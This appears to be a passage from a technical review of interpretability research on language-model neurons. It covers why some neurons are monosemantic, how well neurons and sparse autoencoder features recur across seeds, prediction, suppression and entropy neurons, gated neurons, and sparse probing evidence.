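Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a version of the capacity argument. They assume that a feature's importance falls as 1/*r*^β, where *r* is its importance rank and β is greater than 1. The network divides its capacity, which is proportional to its number of neurons, among the features. Making any one feature cleaner has diminishing returns. In the best division, a feature accounts for a share 1 − (*r*/*r*₀)^β of the variance in its best neuron. Features ranked below the cutoff *r*₀ have no clean signal in any single neuron.

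The table shows the case β = 2, where giving the network four times as many neurons moves the cutoff from 100 to 199.

| Feature's rank | Share of its best neuron's variance | Share with four times as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 75% | 94% |
| 90 | 19% | 80% |
| 150 | 0% | 43% |

If a neuron is recognizable in another model only when its share is at least 75%, the number of recurring neurons doubles from about 50 to 100 while the total number of neurons quadruples. The neurons that already recurred also become cleaner. The model therefore explains both trends by importance alone.

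This result is encouraging for the importance explanation but doesn't test it directly. The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 require a β between about 1.4 and 2, and the researchers assumed this pattern of importance rather than measuring it. They also define importance to include frequency, so the model can't separate the two.

Repeating the seed test at several sizes would remove the differences in data and architecture. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models for this, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Ten seeds would also give a much better estimate of how often each neuron recurs. If a feature had an independent 30% chance of getting a neuron in each model, it would have one in all nine other models only 0.002% of the time.

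### Features that recur without their neurons

Two models can learn the same features even if few of their neurons match. Suppose one model has a clean French neuron, while another spreads French over several neurons that each respond equally to French and three other features. The correlation between the French neuron and any one of these would be only about 0.5. The French neuron would then fail the universality test, even though it is clean and both models represent French.

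Sparse autoencoders can search for features in any direction, so they might show whether features recur more often than neurons do. *Towards Universality* used them to compare a transformer with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, and found that most features were similar. That is much more agreement than the 1–5% for neurons, but the results aren't directly comparable, because an autoencoder is trained to find directions that make activations easy to describe, while the neuron test is limited to the directions of individual neurons.

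The autoencoder's random seed also affects which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia model, and only 42% of the features matched. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder, 30% matched. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an interpretable feature may not recur even when the language model stays the same.

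Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained an autoencoder 96 times on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. If every feature had the same independent chance of recurring, almost all of them would reappear in about 75% of the other runs, the average. Features therefore differ in how reliably retraining recovers them.

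Together, the unstable features spanned roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. But each autoencoder divided that region into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a given direction in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The same could happen with neurons if retrained models represent the same group of related features but divide it among their neurons differently.

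Reported match rates vary widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1–3.9% of features matched between autoencoders trained on the same model, counting a pair only if each feature was the other's closest match. This strict rule probably isn't the main reason for the low rate, because both Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results as taking the closest feature. Paulo and Belrose also found that match rates were lower for larger autoencoders and rose with longer training, so differences like these may matter more than the matching rule.

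Directions are also hard to compare between two separately trained language models. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, reports that transformers trained from different seeds on identical tasks have residual streams that differ by what looks like a random rotation. Two models could then represent the same feature in unrelated directions, so researchers have to compare when features are active instead. This claim is hard to reconcile with the similar patterns along residual-stream coordinates reported in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. It also doesn't explain why most MLP neurons fail to recur, since their activation function prevents them from rotating freely.

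A more direct experiment would take a clean neuron from one model and find the weighted sum of another model's neurons that best predicts its activation on new text. If that sum correlated at 0.95 with the French neuron, but the best single neuron reached only 0.3, the second model would represent French as a direction without giving it a neuron of its own. Researchers would need to repeat the test on an untrained model, because weighted sums of random neurons can also predict many features. If many clean neurons gave this result, the data would determine which features a model represents, and chance would help determine which of them get their own neurons.

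## Why do some neurons that act directly on the output come out clean?

In the later layers of GPT2-medium, almost every neuron that has close counterparts in models trained from other seeds directly raises or lowers the logits of particular tokens. These neurons are unusually easy to describe, because the unembedding shows which tokens they affect. But the unembedding shows only a neuron's effect, and a neuron with one clean effect can still fire for several unrelated reasons.

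### Reading a neuron's effect on each token

Each unit of a neuron's activation changes a token's logit by the dot product of the neuron's output weights and that token's row in the unembedding.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a neuron's output weights are (0.6, −0.2). If the row for "1970" is (2, 0), the dot product is 1.2, so an activation of 2 raises the logit of "1970" by 2.4. If the row for "the" is (0.1, 0.3), the dot product is zero and the neuron has no direct effect on "the".

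GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues summarised each neuron's effects by their variance, kurtosis and skew. Kurtosis is high if a neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest. Skew is positive if the neuron mostly raises those tokens and negative if it mostly lowers them. The table shows these statistics for some idealised neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Type of neuron | Effect on logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
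|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises 200 tokens by 1 | 0.004 | 15.7 | 248 |
| Suppression | Lowers 200 tokens by 1 | 0.004 | −15.7 | 248 |
| Partition | Raises half the tokens by 0.5 and lowers the rest by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear role | Small effects that follow a normal distribution | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

One prediction neuron in GPT2-medium raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't, which helps determine whether the next token starts a new word.

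High kurtosis doesn't prove that the affected tokens belong together. If 100 of the 200 raised tokens were years and the other 100 were city names, the statistics in the table would be the same. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also compared neurons' effects with labels for the tokens, such as whether a token contains a digit.

The calculation is also only approximate, because the model applies LayerNorm to the residual stream just before the unembedding. LayerNorm divides the whole stream by a scale that depends on everything in it, including the neuron's own output, but the calculation treats this scale as fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the resulting error for GPT-2 Small's attention heads averaged about half the size of the true direct effect. They didn't measure the error for neurons.

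### Where prediction and suppression neurons are

Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics for every neuron in five GPT2-medium models with different seeds. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the network, then the mix shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was very similar in all five models and also appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

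Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, such as years, than when it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. Suppose earlier neurons have given years a combined probability of 95%. If a suppression neuron lowers the logit of every year by 1, that probability falls to 87%, which is an improvement if a year follows only 87% of the time in such contexts.

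The models also have many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons average out each other's errors, which is also one explanation for duplicate neurons. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only when the neurons fire and which tokens they affect. A stronger test would remove the neurons that suppress year tokens and check whether the model then gives those tokens too much probability.

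If the explanation is right, the model uses a group of neurons for years, so "years" doesn't have its own neuron in the strict sense. Each neuron in the group may still have a clean effect on the output.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A neuron with large output weights normally has a large effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues found an exception in the last layer of GPT2-medium. The neuron had the 15th-largest weights in the model despite weight decay, but its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

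They called it an entropy neuron because raising its activation usually increased the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across possible next tokens, and is zero when one token has all of it.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such neurons work. They write in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, so they hardly change the logits directly. But their output increases the residual stream's norm, so LayerNorm divides everything in the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits towards zero.

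Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The table shows what happens when a neuron adds a component that is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and that the unembedding maps to zero. The component's length is given relative to the stream's original length, and we ignore any constant terms in the logits.

| Length of added component | LayerNorm scale | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
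|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 1.73 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 1.26, 0.63, 0 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The scale follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Doubling it requires a component of length √3, or about 1.73, because √(1 + 3) = 2. This helps explain why entropy neurons tend to have large output weights. The tokens keep the same ranking, so the model becomes less confident without changing its top prediction.

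Halving the logits hedges against being wrong. It raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the top token is correct, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third token is correct. If those are the only two possibilities, halving lowers the average loss as long as the top token is correct less than 87% of the time.

Stolfo and colleagues saw this pattern for neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was correct, but prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong. In one passage, it was active on the fragment "Mes", where the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy".

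Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that lowered entropy when they raised its activation. It is in the second-to-last layer of GPT2-medium, and its output weights point nearly opposite to those of the entropy neuron (cosine similarity −0.89). Whether a neuron raises or lowers entropy should also depend on what is already in the stream. If the stream has an invisible component of −2 and the neuron adds 1, the scale falls from 2.24 to 1.41 and the logits grow. This might be why raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy.

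### Separating the direct effect from the effect through LayerNorm

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues measured each neuron's effect in two ways:

1. They set the neuron's activation to its average, let LayerNorm recalculate its scale, and measured the absolute change in loss. This is the neuron's total effect.
2. They repeated the ablation but kept the scale at its original value. This gives the direct effect, without any contribution from the change of scale.
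3. They divided the direct effect by the total effect and subtracted the result from 1. If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, LayerNorm accounts for 80%.

An experiment in GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the last layer, using about 25,000 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total effect was about equal to the direct effect. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small part of the total.

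They then looked for directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding splits GPT-2 Small's residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the logits respond to that direction. The values drop sharply to nearly zero for about the last dozen directions. Stolfo and colleagues call the space these directions span an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

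Surprisingly, training leaves such a space even though 768 dimensions are already few for representing 50,257 tokens. One possible cause is dropout, which sets random values in the network to zero during training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially for the ten or so weakest directions. If this holds more widely, whether a model has strong entropy neurons depends partly on its training settings. But they compared only one pair of models, and they measured the space available to entropy neurons, not how many formed.

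Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models, including GPT-2 Medium. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but for only about 30–40% in two Pythia models and Gemma 2B. So the mechanism seems to be common, but in some models most of the effect does not come through LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by gradually replacing LayerNorm's changing scale with fixed numbers while continuing to train GPT-2 models. Ablating any of three entropy neurons changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence that these neurons act through the scale. The entropy neurons also weakened in a model that kept LayerNorm and received the same amount of extra training, so the training explains part of the drop, but their effect disappeared completely only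 without LayerNorm.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. The loss of the entropy neurons may have contributed, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network also became worse at handling uncertainty.

### Small changes to the logits can still matter

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows why writing to the "null space" can directly affect the prediction, despite the name. If "cup" and "glass" have nearly equal logits, a tiny change in the difference between them can change which one the model predicts. A much larger change to the logits of two implausible tokens would hardly affect the prediction.

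Xu tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by changing the final residual stream along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, even with the normalisation scale held fixed. The most likely tokens tend to differ along these directions, although the vocabulary as a whole hardly does. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

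Xu didn't test entropy neurons, and the null space in Stolfo and colleagues' study was narrower, at 1–2% of the dimensions. But the result suggests that some entropy neurons may both shrink all the logits and shift the balance between the leading candidates. This might be part of why LayerNorm explains less than half of their effect in Pythia.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of a second effect. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model could copy the false answer, give the one it learned in training, or give another answer. They then fixed each of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at its average activation.

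Ablating these neurons made the model switch to copying on 2.5% of the prompts where it had originally given some other answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. On prompts where it had given the answer from training, the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%. The neurons therefore seem to restrain copying, but only slightly in this model, and they rarely determined whether the model gave the learned answer or the copied one.

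Shrinking the logits alone doesn't easily explain these switches, because the models always chose the token with the highest logit, and scaling all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which is highest. The neurons may have had a small direct effect on the leading tokens. Or the switches may come from the constant that LayerNorm adds after dividing by the scale. The constant's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest, so the order can change.

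Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable sign of entropy neurons in every model.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues discovered another type of neuron that affects confidence, which they call a token-frequency neuron. It changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data.

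Suppose three tokens make up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the training data. If we take the natural logarithms of these frequencies and subtract their average, we get 2.3, 0 and −2.3. A token-frequency neuron might change the three logits by +1.15, 0 and −1.15, or by the same amounts with the signs reversed.

This can regulate confidence because a model with no information about the context does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. In Pythia 410M, less certain predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies.

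The researchers ablated each neuron in the last layer, then restored the part of the logits that follows token frequency. If this undid much of the change in loss, the neuron acted largely through frequency. They found such neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, the frequency pattern accounted for about 60% of the clearest examples' effect on loss, so these neurons also do other things.

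One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet it brings the model's predictions closer to the tokens' overall frequencies. This is likely because the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequencies justify.

Prediction neurons affect few tokens, while token-frequency neurons affect nearly all of them. Kurtosis is therefore a poor test of whether a neuron has a single role in the output, because a neuron can follow one simple rule and still change every logit.

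### Gated neurons in newer models

Most of these results come from models whose neurons have a single vector of input weights. Newer models such as Llama and OLMo use gated neurons, which have two, one for the gate and one for the linear input. Each neuron applies an activation function to its gate value, multiplies the result by its linear input, and adds its output weights, scaled by this product, to the residual stream. When the gate is open, a positive linear input adds the output direction and a negative one subtracts it, so the same neuron can promote a set of tokens in one context and suppress them in another.

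*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies the neurons of 12 such models by comparing the directions each neuron reads with the direction it writes. An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction it detects, while a depletion neuron weakens one. In the "conditional" versions, the gate reads a different direction, which acts as a condition for the change.

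In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons wrote in a direction close to one they read from, and in some early-middle layers the share rose to half. Most of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In the last few layers, the balance shifted towards depletion neurons. All 12 models followed this broad pattern.

This resembles the shift from prediction to suppression in GPT-2, but depletion differs from suppression. A suppression neuron makes certain tokens less likely, while a depletion neuron writes against what it reads, so a depletion neuron can also be a prediction neuron. In GPT-2, depletion neurons are mostly in the early layers.

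Gerstner and Schütze also looked for neurons with output roles in OLMo-7B. Using a very strict kurtosis threshold, they classified 1,729 of about 352,000 neurons (0.5%) as prediction or suppression neurons, most of them in the final layers. Only two neurons in the last layer qualified as entropy neurons. These counts depend heavily on the thresholds, so they don't show that such neurons are rarer in newer models.

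A gated neuron also isn't fully off when its gate is closed. If it uses SiLU, a common activation function that is slightly negative for negative inputs, then with a linear input of 2 it adds 1.46 times its output weights at a gate value of 1 and subtracts 0.54 times those weights at a gate value of −1. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that 62–83% of neurons in the middle layers of ten gated models had closed gates on a given token. Together, these neurons subtracted a noticeable part of the layer's input.

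Inferring a gated neuron's role from its weights alone is therefore risky. A neuron whose weights seem to strengthen "review" could slightly weaken it whenever the gate is closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan focused on layers before those that contain most output neurons, so it is unclear how much this matters for prediction and suppression neurons.

### Why the output might favor clean neurons

One possible reason is that no later layer can remove interference from the last MLP layer. If a neuron that raises the logits of years also raises those of city names, the error directly changes the final probabilities. If a small error like this arose in an earlier layer, a later neuron's threshold could remove it before it reached the output.

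But the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, makes many errors harmless. Suppose a city name has a logit 10 below that of the correct token. Raising it by 1 increases its probability from about 0.005% to 0.012%, which hardly affects the loss. A neuron could therefore raise the logits of both years and city names with little effect on the loss if the two were rarely plausible in the same context. Interference should increase the loss mainly when it is between tokens that are plausible in the same context. Other neurons in the last layer can also cancel some of the errors, because their outputs add up before the softmax.

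The position of prediction neurons only partly supports this explanation. They become more common towards the end of the model, but their numbers are already increasing from halfway through GPT2-medium, where many later layers could still correct mistakes.

Another possible reason is that the output has a ready-made set of features. The model must give every token a logit, and the training data determine which tokens are likely in the same contexts. If all year tokens have similar rows in the unembedding, one output direction can raise all their logits at once. A neuron that writes in this direction will have a clean effect on years, whatever makes it fire.

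This would also explain why prediction neurons become more common with depth, as the residual stream increasingly represents what the next token will be. We therefore can't use depth alone to decide between the two explanations. We could separate them by comparing token sets that the unembedding represents equally well but whose members differ in how often they compete with other plausible tokens. If interference matters, neurons should be cleaner for the sets with more competition.

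Part of the pattern may also come from how we measure it. The unembedding gives researchers a label for every output, but they have no such labels for the directions that middle layers write. A middle-layer neuron could have an equally clean effect on one internal feature, and its effect on the tokens would still look like noise.

The explanation that best fits entropy neurons is that some properties of the output can be controlled with a single number. To make a prediction less certain, the model has to increase the length of the residual stream, and a single neuron can do that without specifying anything about individual tokens.

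But several neurons can share a control that needs only one number, because their outputs can add up along the same direction. The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small, for example, respond at different times. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect a shared direction than a dedicated neuron.

Larger groups can also handle one broad task. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ablated neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the change in loss on rare tokens. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large influence, and there was no similar group for common tokens. These neurons' activations were more closely related than those of random neurons, so they seem to work partly together. But the group was defined by its effect on the loss, so each neuron in it could still have its own narrower role.

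### One effect, several causes

A neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" is ambiguous, which matters because the two phrases should lead to different predictions. The ambiguity is harmless when both inputs should lead to the same prediction. For example, a neuron could fire after "born in" and after a copyright symbol and raise the logits of years in both cases, and no later layer would have to distinguish the two.

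So we should expect some neurons near the output to have one clear effect on the prediction, even though different kinds of text make them fire. Such a neuron is dedicated to one feature if we define the feature as "a year is likely next", but polysemantic if we define its features by the text that makes it fire.

Gerstner and Schütze's case studies show how varied the causes can be. They chose six neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B with especially clear effects on the output, one for each of their input-output classes. The table describes five of these neurons.

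| Token promoted | What the neuron detects | Text with strong activation |
|---|---|---|
| "review" | "Review" is already likely | The line break after a description of an e-book |
| "well" | Two different signs that "well" is likely | "Oh", just before ", well" |
| "these" | "Today" or "nowadays" is likely, but "these" isn't | A sentence about how quickly social media tools change |
| "when" | Words about time are likely, but "when" isn't | "puts you on multiple webpages at" |
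| "there" | Two different signs that a place comes next | "here or" |

The neuron for "these" makes sense because "these days" fits a sentence about the present, but nobody could predict what the neuron detects just from its effect on the output.

The sixth neuron affects the logit of "again". Its strong positive activations lower this logit, often at punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Its strongest negative activations raise it, but occur in text with no obvious connection to the word. Weaker negative activations also occur where "again" would fit, such as after "once". The neuron therefore has a clear effect on one word but fires in at least three different situations.

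About 60% of the prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B write in a direction that isn't close to either direction they read, where "close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. This is further evidence that the output doesn't reveal the input, but it isn't evidence of several causes, since a neuron can detect a single thing and write something different. The threshold is also strict, and many of the neurons that fall short of it still write partly along a direction they read.

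Some gated neurons may also be cleaner on the input side because they have two sets of input weights. If the gate and the linear input respond to different signs of the same concept, the neuron has a strong positive activation only when both signs are present. This excludes many contexts that contain only one. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and the neurons for "well" and "there" are examples.

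Entropy neurons are best understood in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took sequences of 100 tokens and repeated each one. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small became much more confident and neuron 2378 became more active. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the model's entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, it fell by at most 20%.

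The signal comes at least partly from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When the researchers made the most important of these heads attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. So the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, not to the particular token the head promotes.

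Another entropy neuron, number 2870, fires mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is most likely to be a mistake. For example, a second "Mr." might refer to someone other than the "Mr. Smith" mentioned earlier. Both neurons reduce the model's confidence, but at different stages of the same repetition.

These experiments identify a specific cause of each neuron's activity but don't show that it is the only one. A more complete test would use text without repetition, collect cases where neuron 2378 is active at levels across its whole range, and check whether one property of the text explains them. If the neuron were active for many unrelated reasons whenever the model is likely to be overconfident, it would still be a clean control for confidence, but not a detector of repeated text.

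## Do the clean neurons found in language models fit the theories?

Most explanations for clean neurons come from small networks and artificial data, where researchers know every feature. The explanations make different predictions about which features should have their own neurons in a language model. The table compares these predictions with what researchers have observed.

| Explanation | Prediction | Observation | Fit |
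|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | The features that lower the loss most have their own neurons | Removing a French neuron raises the loss on French text, but nobody has compared the total importance of dedicated and shared features | Plausible |
| Frequency | Frequent features have their own neurons more often than rare ones | Kinds of text often have them and word pairs don't, but the two differ in more than frequency | Plausible |
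| Nonlinear gate | Features that need a threshold have their own neurons, and features that don't need one lack them | Word pairs need a threshold but share neurons, while single letters have neurons without needing a threshold | Poor |
| Direct role in the output | Neurons near the output are cleaner | Many have a clean effect on the output but fire for several reasons | Good for effects, poor for causes |
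| Chance | Different features get neurons in each training run | Some neurons recur across all five GPT-2 models, but most don't | Poor for the neurons that recur |

### Sparse probing

Much of the evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who searched seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether the input has a certain feature. A sparse probe can use only a few neurons:

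1. The researchers labelled text for a feature, such as whether it was French.
2. They ran the model on the text and recorded the activations of its MLP neurons.
3. They selected the most useful neurons, usually starting with those whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature.
4. They trained a classifier on the selected neurons and measured its F1 score on new text.

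If a probe that uses one neuron scores well, the feature may have its own neuron. If the probe needs several neurons to score well, the model may spread the feature over them, or the feature may be a combination of narrower ones. For example, a model could represent "athlete" with a separate neuron for each sport.

The study covered more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people. A high score did not guarantee a clean neuron. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

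The score didn't reflect this because headings were rare among the negative examples. Suppose a test has 1,000 tokens from titles and 1,000 random other tokens, only one of which is in a heading. A neuron that fires on both titles and headings would have a precision of 99.9% on this test. If headings are as common as titles in ordinary text, its precision there would be 50%.

### Word pairs share neurons

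Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 word pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". For each pair, they used 2,000 excerpts that ended with the pair and 8,000 that ended with only one of its words in the same position. They found many neurons that distinguished the two groups almost perfectly.

On a wider range of text, these neurons, including the one for "prime factors" and "International Coven", also fired on many unrelated phrases. But a few shared neurons could together identify a word pair. When the researchers added up the activations of three neurons in the same layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, even though each neuron also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly.

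This works if the neurons' other triggers differ. Suppose "social security" activates all three neurons at 1, while "prime factors" activates one at 2 and the other two at 0. The sums are 3 and 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

The 50 best single neurons identified word pairs better than the 50 best random combinations of neurons. So the model seems to represent word pairs with particular sets of neurons, as the toy model with a hidden ReLU did with shared features, rather than with arbitrary directions.

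Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights. In an idealised model of shared phrase detectors, neurons need large input weights and large negative biases. In Pythia, this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers, which they took as a sign of more superposition there. This is weak evidence on its own, because the universal neurons in GPT-2 also have large weights and negative biases, and in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues the clean neurons were the ones with negative biases. A negative bias suggests that a neuron detects something rare, but it doesn't show how many rare things the neuron detects.

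### Kinds of text often have their own neurons

The cleanest neurons in the study responded to the kind of text a token came from. Most were in the middle layers. Besides the French neuron, the researchers found neurons for US patent documents and for code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on it only in Go code. This distinction is useful because the text that follows "return" depends on the language.

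These neurons don't match human categories exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, and many code neurons don't fire on code comments.

The 8% rise in loss from zeroing the French neuron was in the smallest model. In the largest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two neurons aren't enough to establish a trend, but the result suggests that a larger model depends much less on any one such neuron. The feature could be just as important in the larger model if other neurons carry some of the same information.

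The researchers also found neurons for a person's gender, for their occupation and for whether they were alive. Ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect when the model classified people by those facts. Other neurons may duplicate the information, or the model may have worked out the fact in an earlier layer. Either way, a neuron can match a feature well without being important by itself.

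### Why the two groups might differ

Importance may explain why features like French text get their own neurons, but kinds of text differ from word pairs in several ways.

| | Word pair | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Where the feature is active | At the end of the pair | On most tokens in a passage |
| Number of such features | Very large | Much smaller |
| Overlap with similar features | Only one pair can end at a given token | Languages rarely mix, but a language occurs with many topics and styles |
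| Evidence for the feature | Two words, both present or not | Many small clues |

If French makes up 1% of tokens and the phrase "social security" ends at one token in 100,000, the French feature is active 1,000 times as often. It can therefore lower the total loss much more, even if it helps less on each token. This comparison can't separate frequency from importance, because both favor French.

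The last two rows matter because Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Suppose the directions of features A and B overlap by 0.3, and each feature is either absent or present at strength 1.

- If only B is present, the reading for A is 0.3, compared with 1 if only A is present. A threshold can separate these. This is alternating interference.
- If both are present, the reading for A is 1.3, but it should mean the same as a reading of 1. Correcting this requires a ceiling as well as a threshold. This is simultaneous interference.

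Word pairs avoid the second problem because two of them can't end at the same token. They also make the first problem easy to solve, since a pair is either present or absent. But evidence for French accumulates gradually, so a model may treat it more like a continuous quantity. A reading of 0.3 could then mean either weak evidence for A or full-strength B, and no threshold can separate the two cases.

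The French neuron was nearly inactive on the other languages in the test, even though French and German text rarely occur together and so, according to the storage formulas, the two features could share a neuron with little harm. Graded evidence would be a reason to give them separate neurons, but nobody has tested this by comparing features that differ only in how gradual their evidence is.

### Clean neurons that rarely fire

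The frequency explanation seems to conflict with the finding that universal neurons fire less often than other neurons in the same layer. If frequent features get their own neurons, we might expect clean neurons to fire often.

The conflict disappears once we distinguish how often a neuron fires from how often each of its features is active. A shared neuron fires whenever any of its features is present. If it has ten independent features and each is active 1% of the time, it fires on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of inputs, or about 9.6%.

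| Features on the neuron | Frequency of each feature | Neuron's firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The dedicated neuron in the first row fires about half as often as the shared neuron in the second, although its feature is five times as frequent as any of the shared neuron's features. A shared neuron can also fire less often than a dedicated one, as the last row shows.

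Most clean neurons could fire less often than shared ones even if frequency alone determined which features got their own neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 1,000 features. The most frequent feature is active on 10% of inputs, and frequency is inversely proportional to rank, so the second is active on 5%, the third on 3.3%, and so on. Each of the 50 most frequent features gets its own neuron, and the other 950 share the remaining 50 neurons evenly.

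A typical shared neuron then fires on about 0.6% of inputs. The features ranked 17th to 50th are all less frequent than that, so 34 of the 50 dedicated neurons fire less often than a typical shared neuron. Dedicated neurons have a higher average, 0.9%, because a few fire very often.

The low firing rates of universal neurons neither support nor weaken the frequency explanation. A useful test would compare how often a clean neuron's feature occurs with how often each feature on a shared neuron occurs. This would require a nearly complete list of the shared neuron's features.

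### What a gate or an output role can explain

Word pairs are the clearest problem for the gate explanation, because they need an activation function but share neurons anyway.

The evidence on features that don't need a gate is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons that represented particular prefixes and suffixes. They suggest the model doesn't need such neurons because a prefix or suffix belongs to a single token, and the vector the model looks up for that token can already contain the information. But the same is true of a token's first letter, and the GPT-2 models have recurring neurons for 18 letters. A token's vector may contain a feature in a form that later layers can't easily use, and a neuron might then amplify the feature or separate it from others.

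For the output explanation, researchers can measure how strongly a neuron's output weights favor a few tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* tracked this measure through the training of OLMo-2-7B. It rose sharply early on and was highest in the middle and final layers. Training therefore creates these neurons, and they occur in the middle of the network as well as at the end.

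### What changes in larger models

If more neurons mean less competition, some features that share neurons in a small model should get their own in a larger one. Gurnee and colleagues found this on average, but the pattern varied between features.

| Type of feature | What happened as Pythia models grew |
|---|---|
| Programming languages and facts about people | Fewer neurons were enough to identify many of them |
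| Parts of speech and word pairs | Little change |
| Some simple properties of a token's spelling | The smallest models concentrated them in fewer neurons |

Larger models also give researchers more neurons to choose from, so the best one could score higher by luck. Luck is probably not the main cause, since it should have raised the scores for word pairs too.

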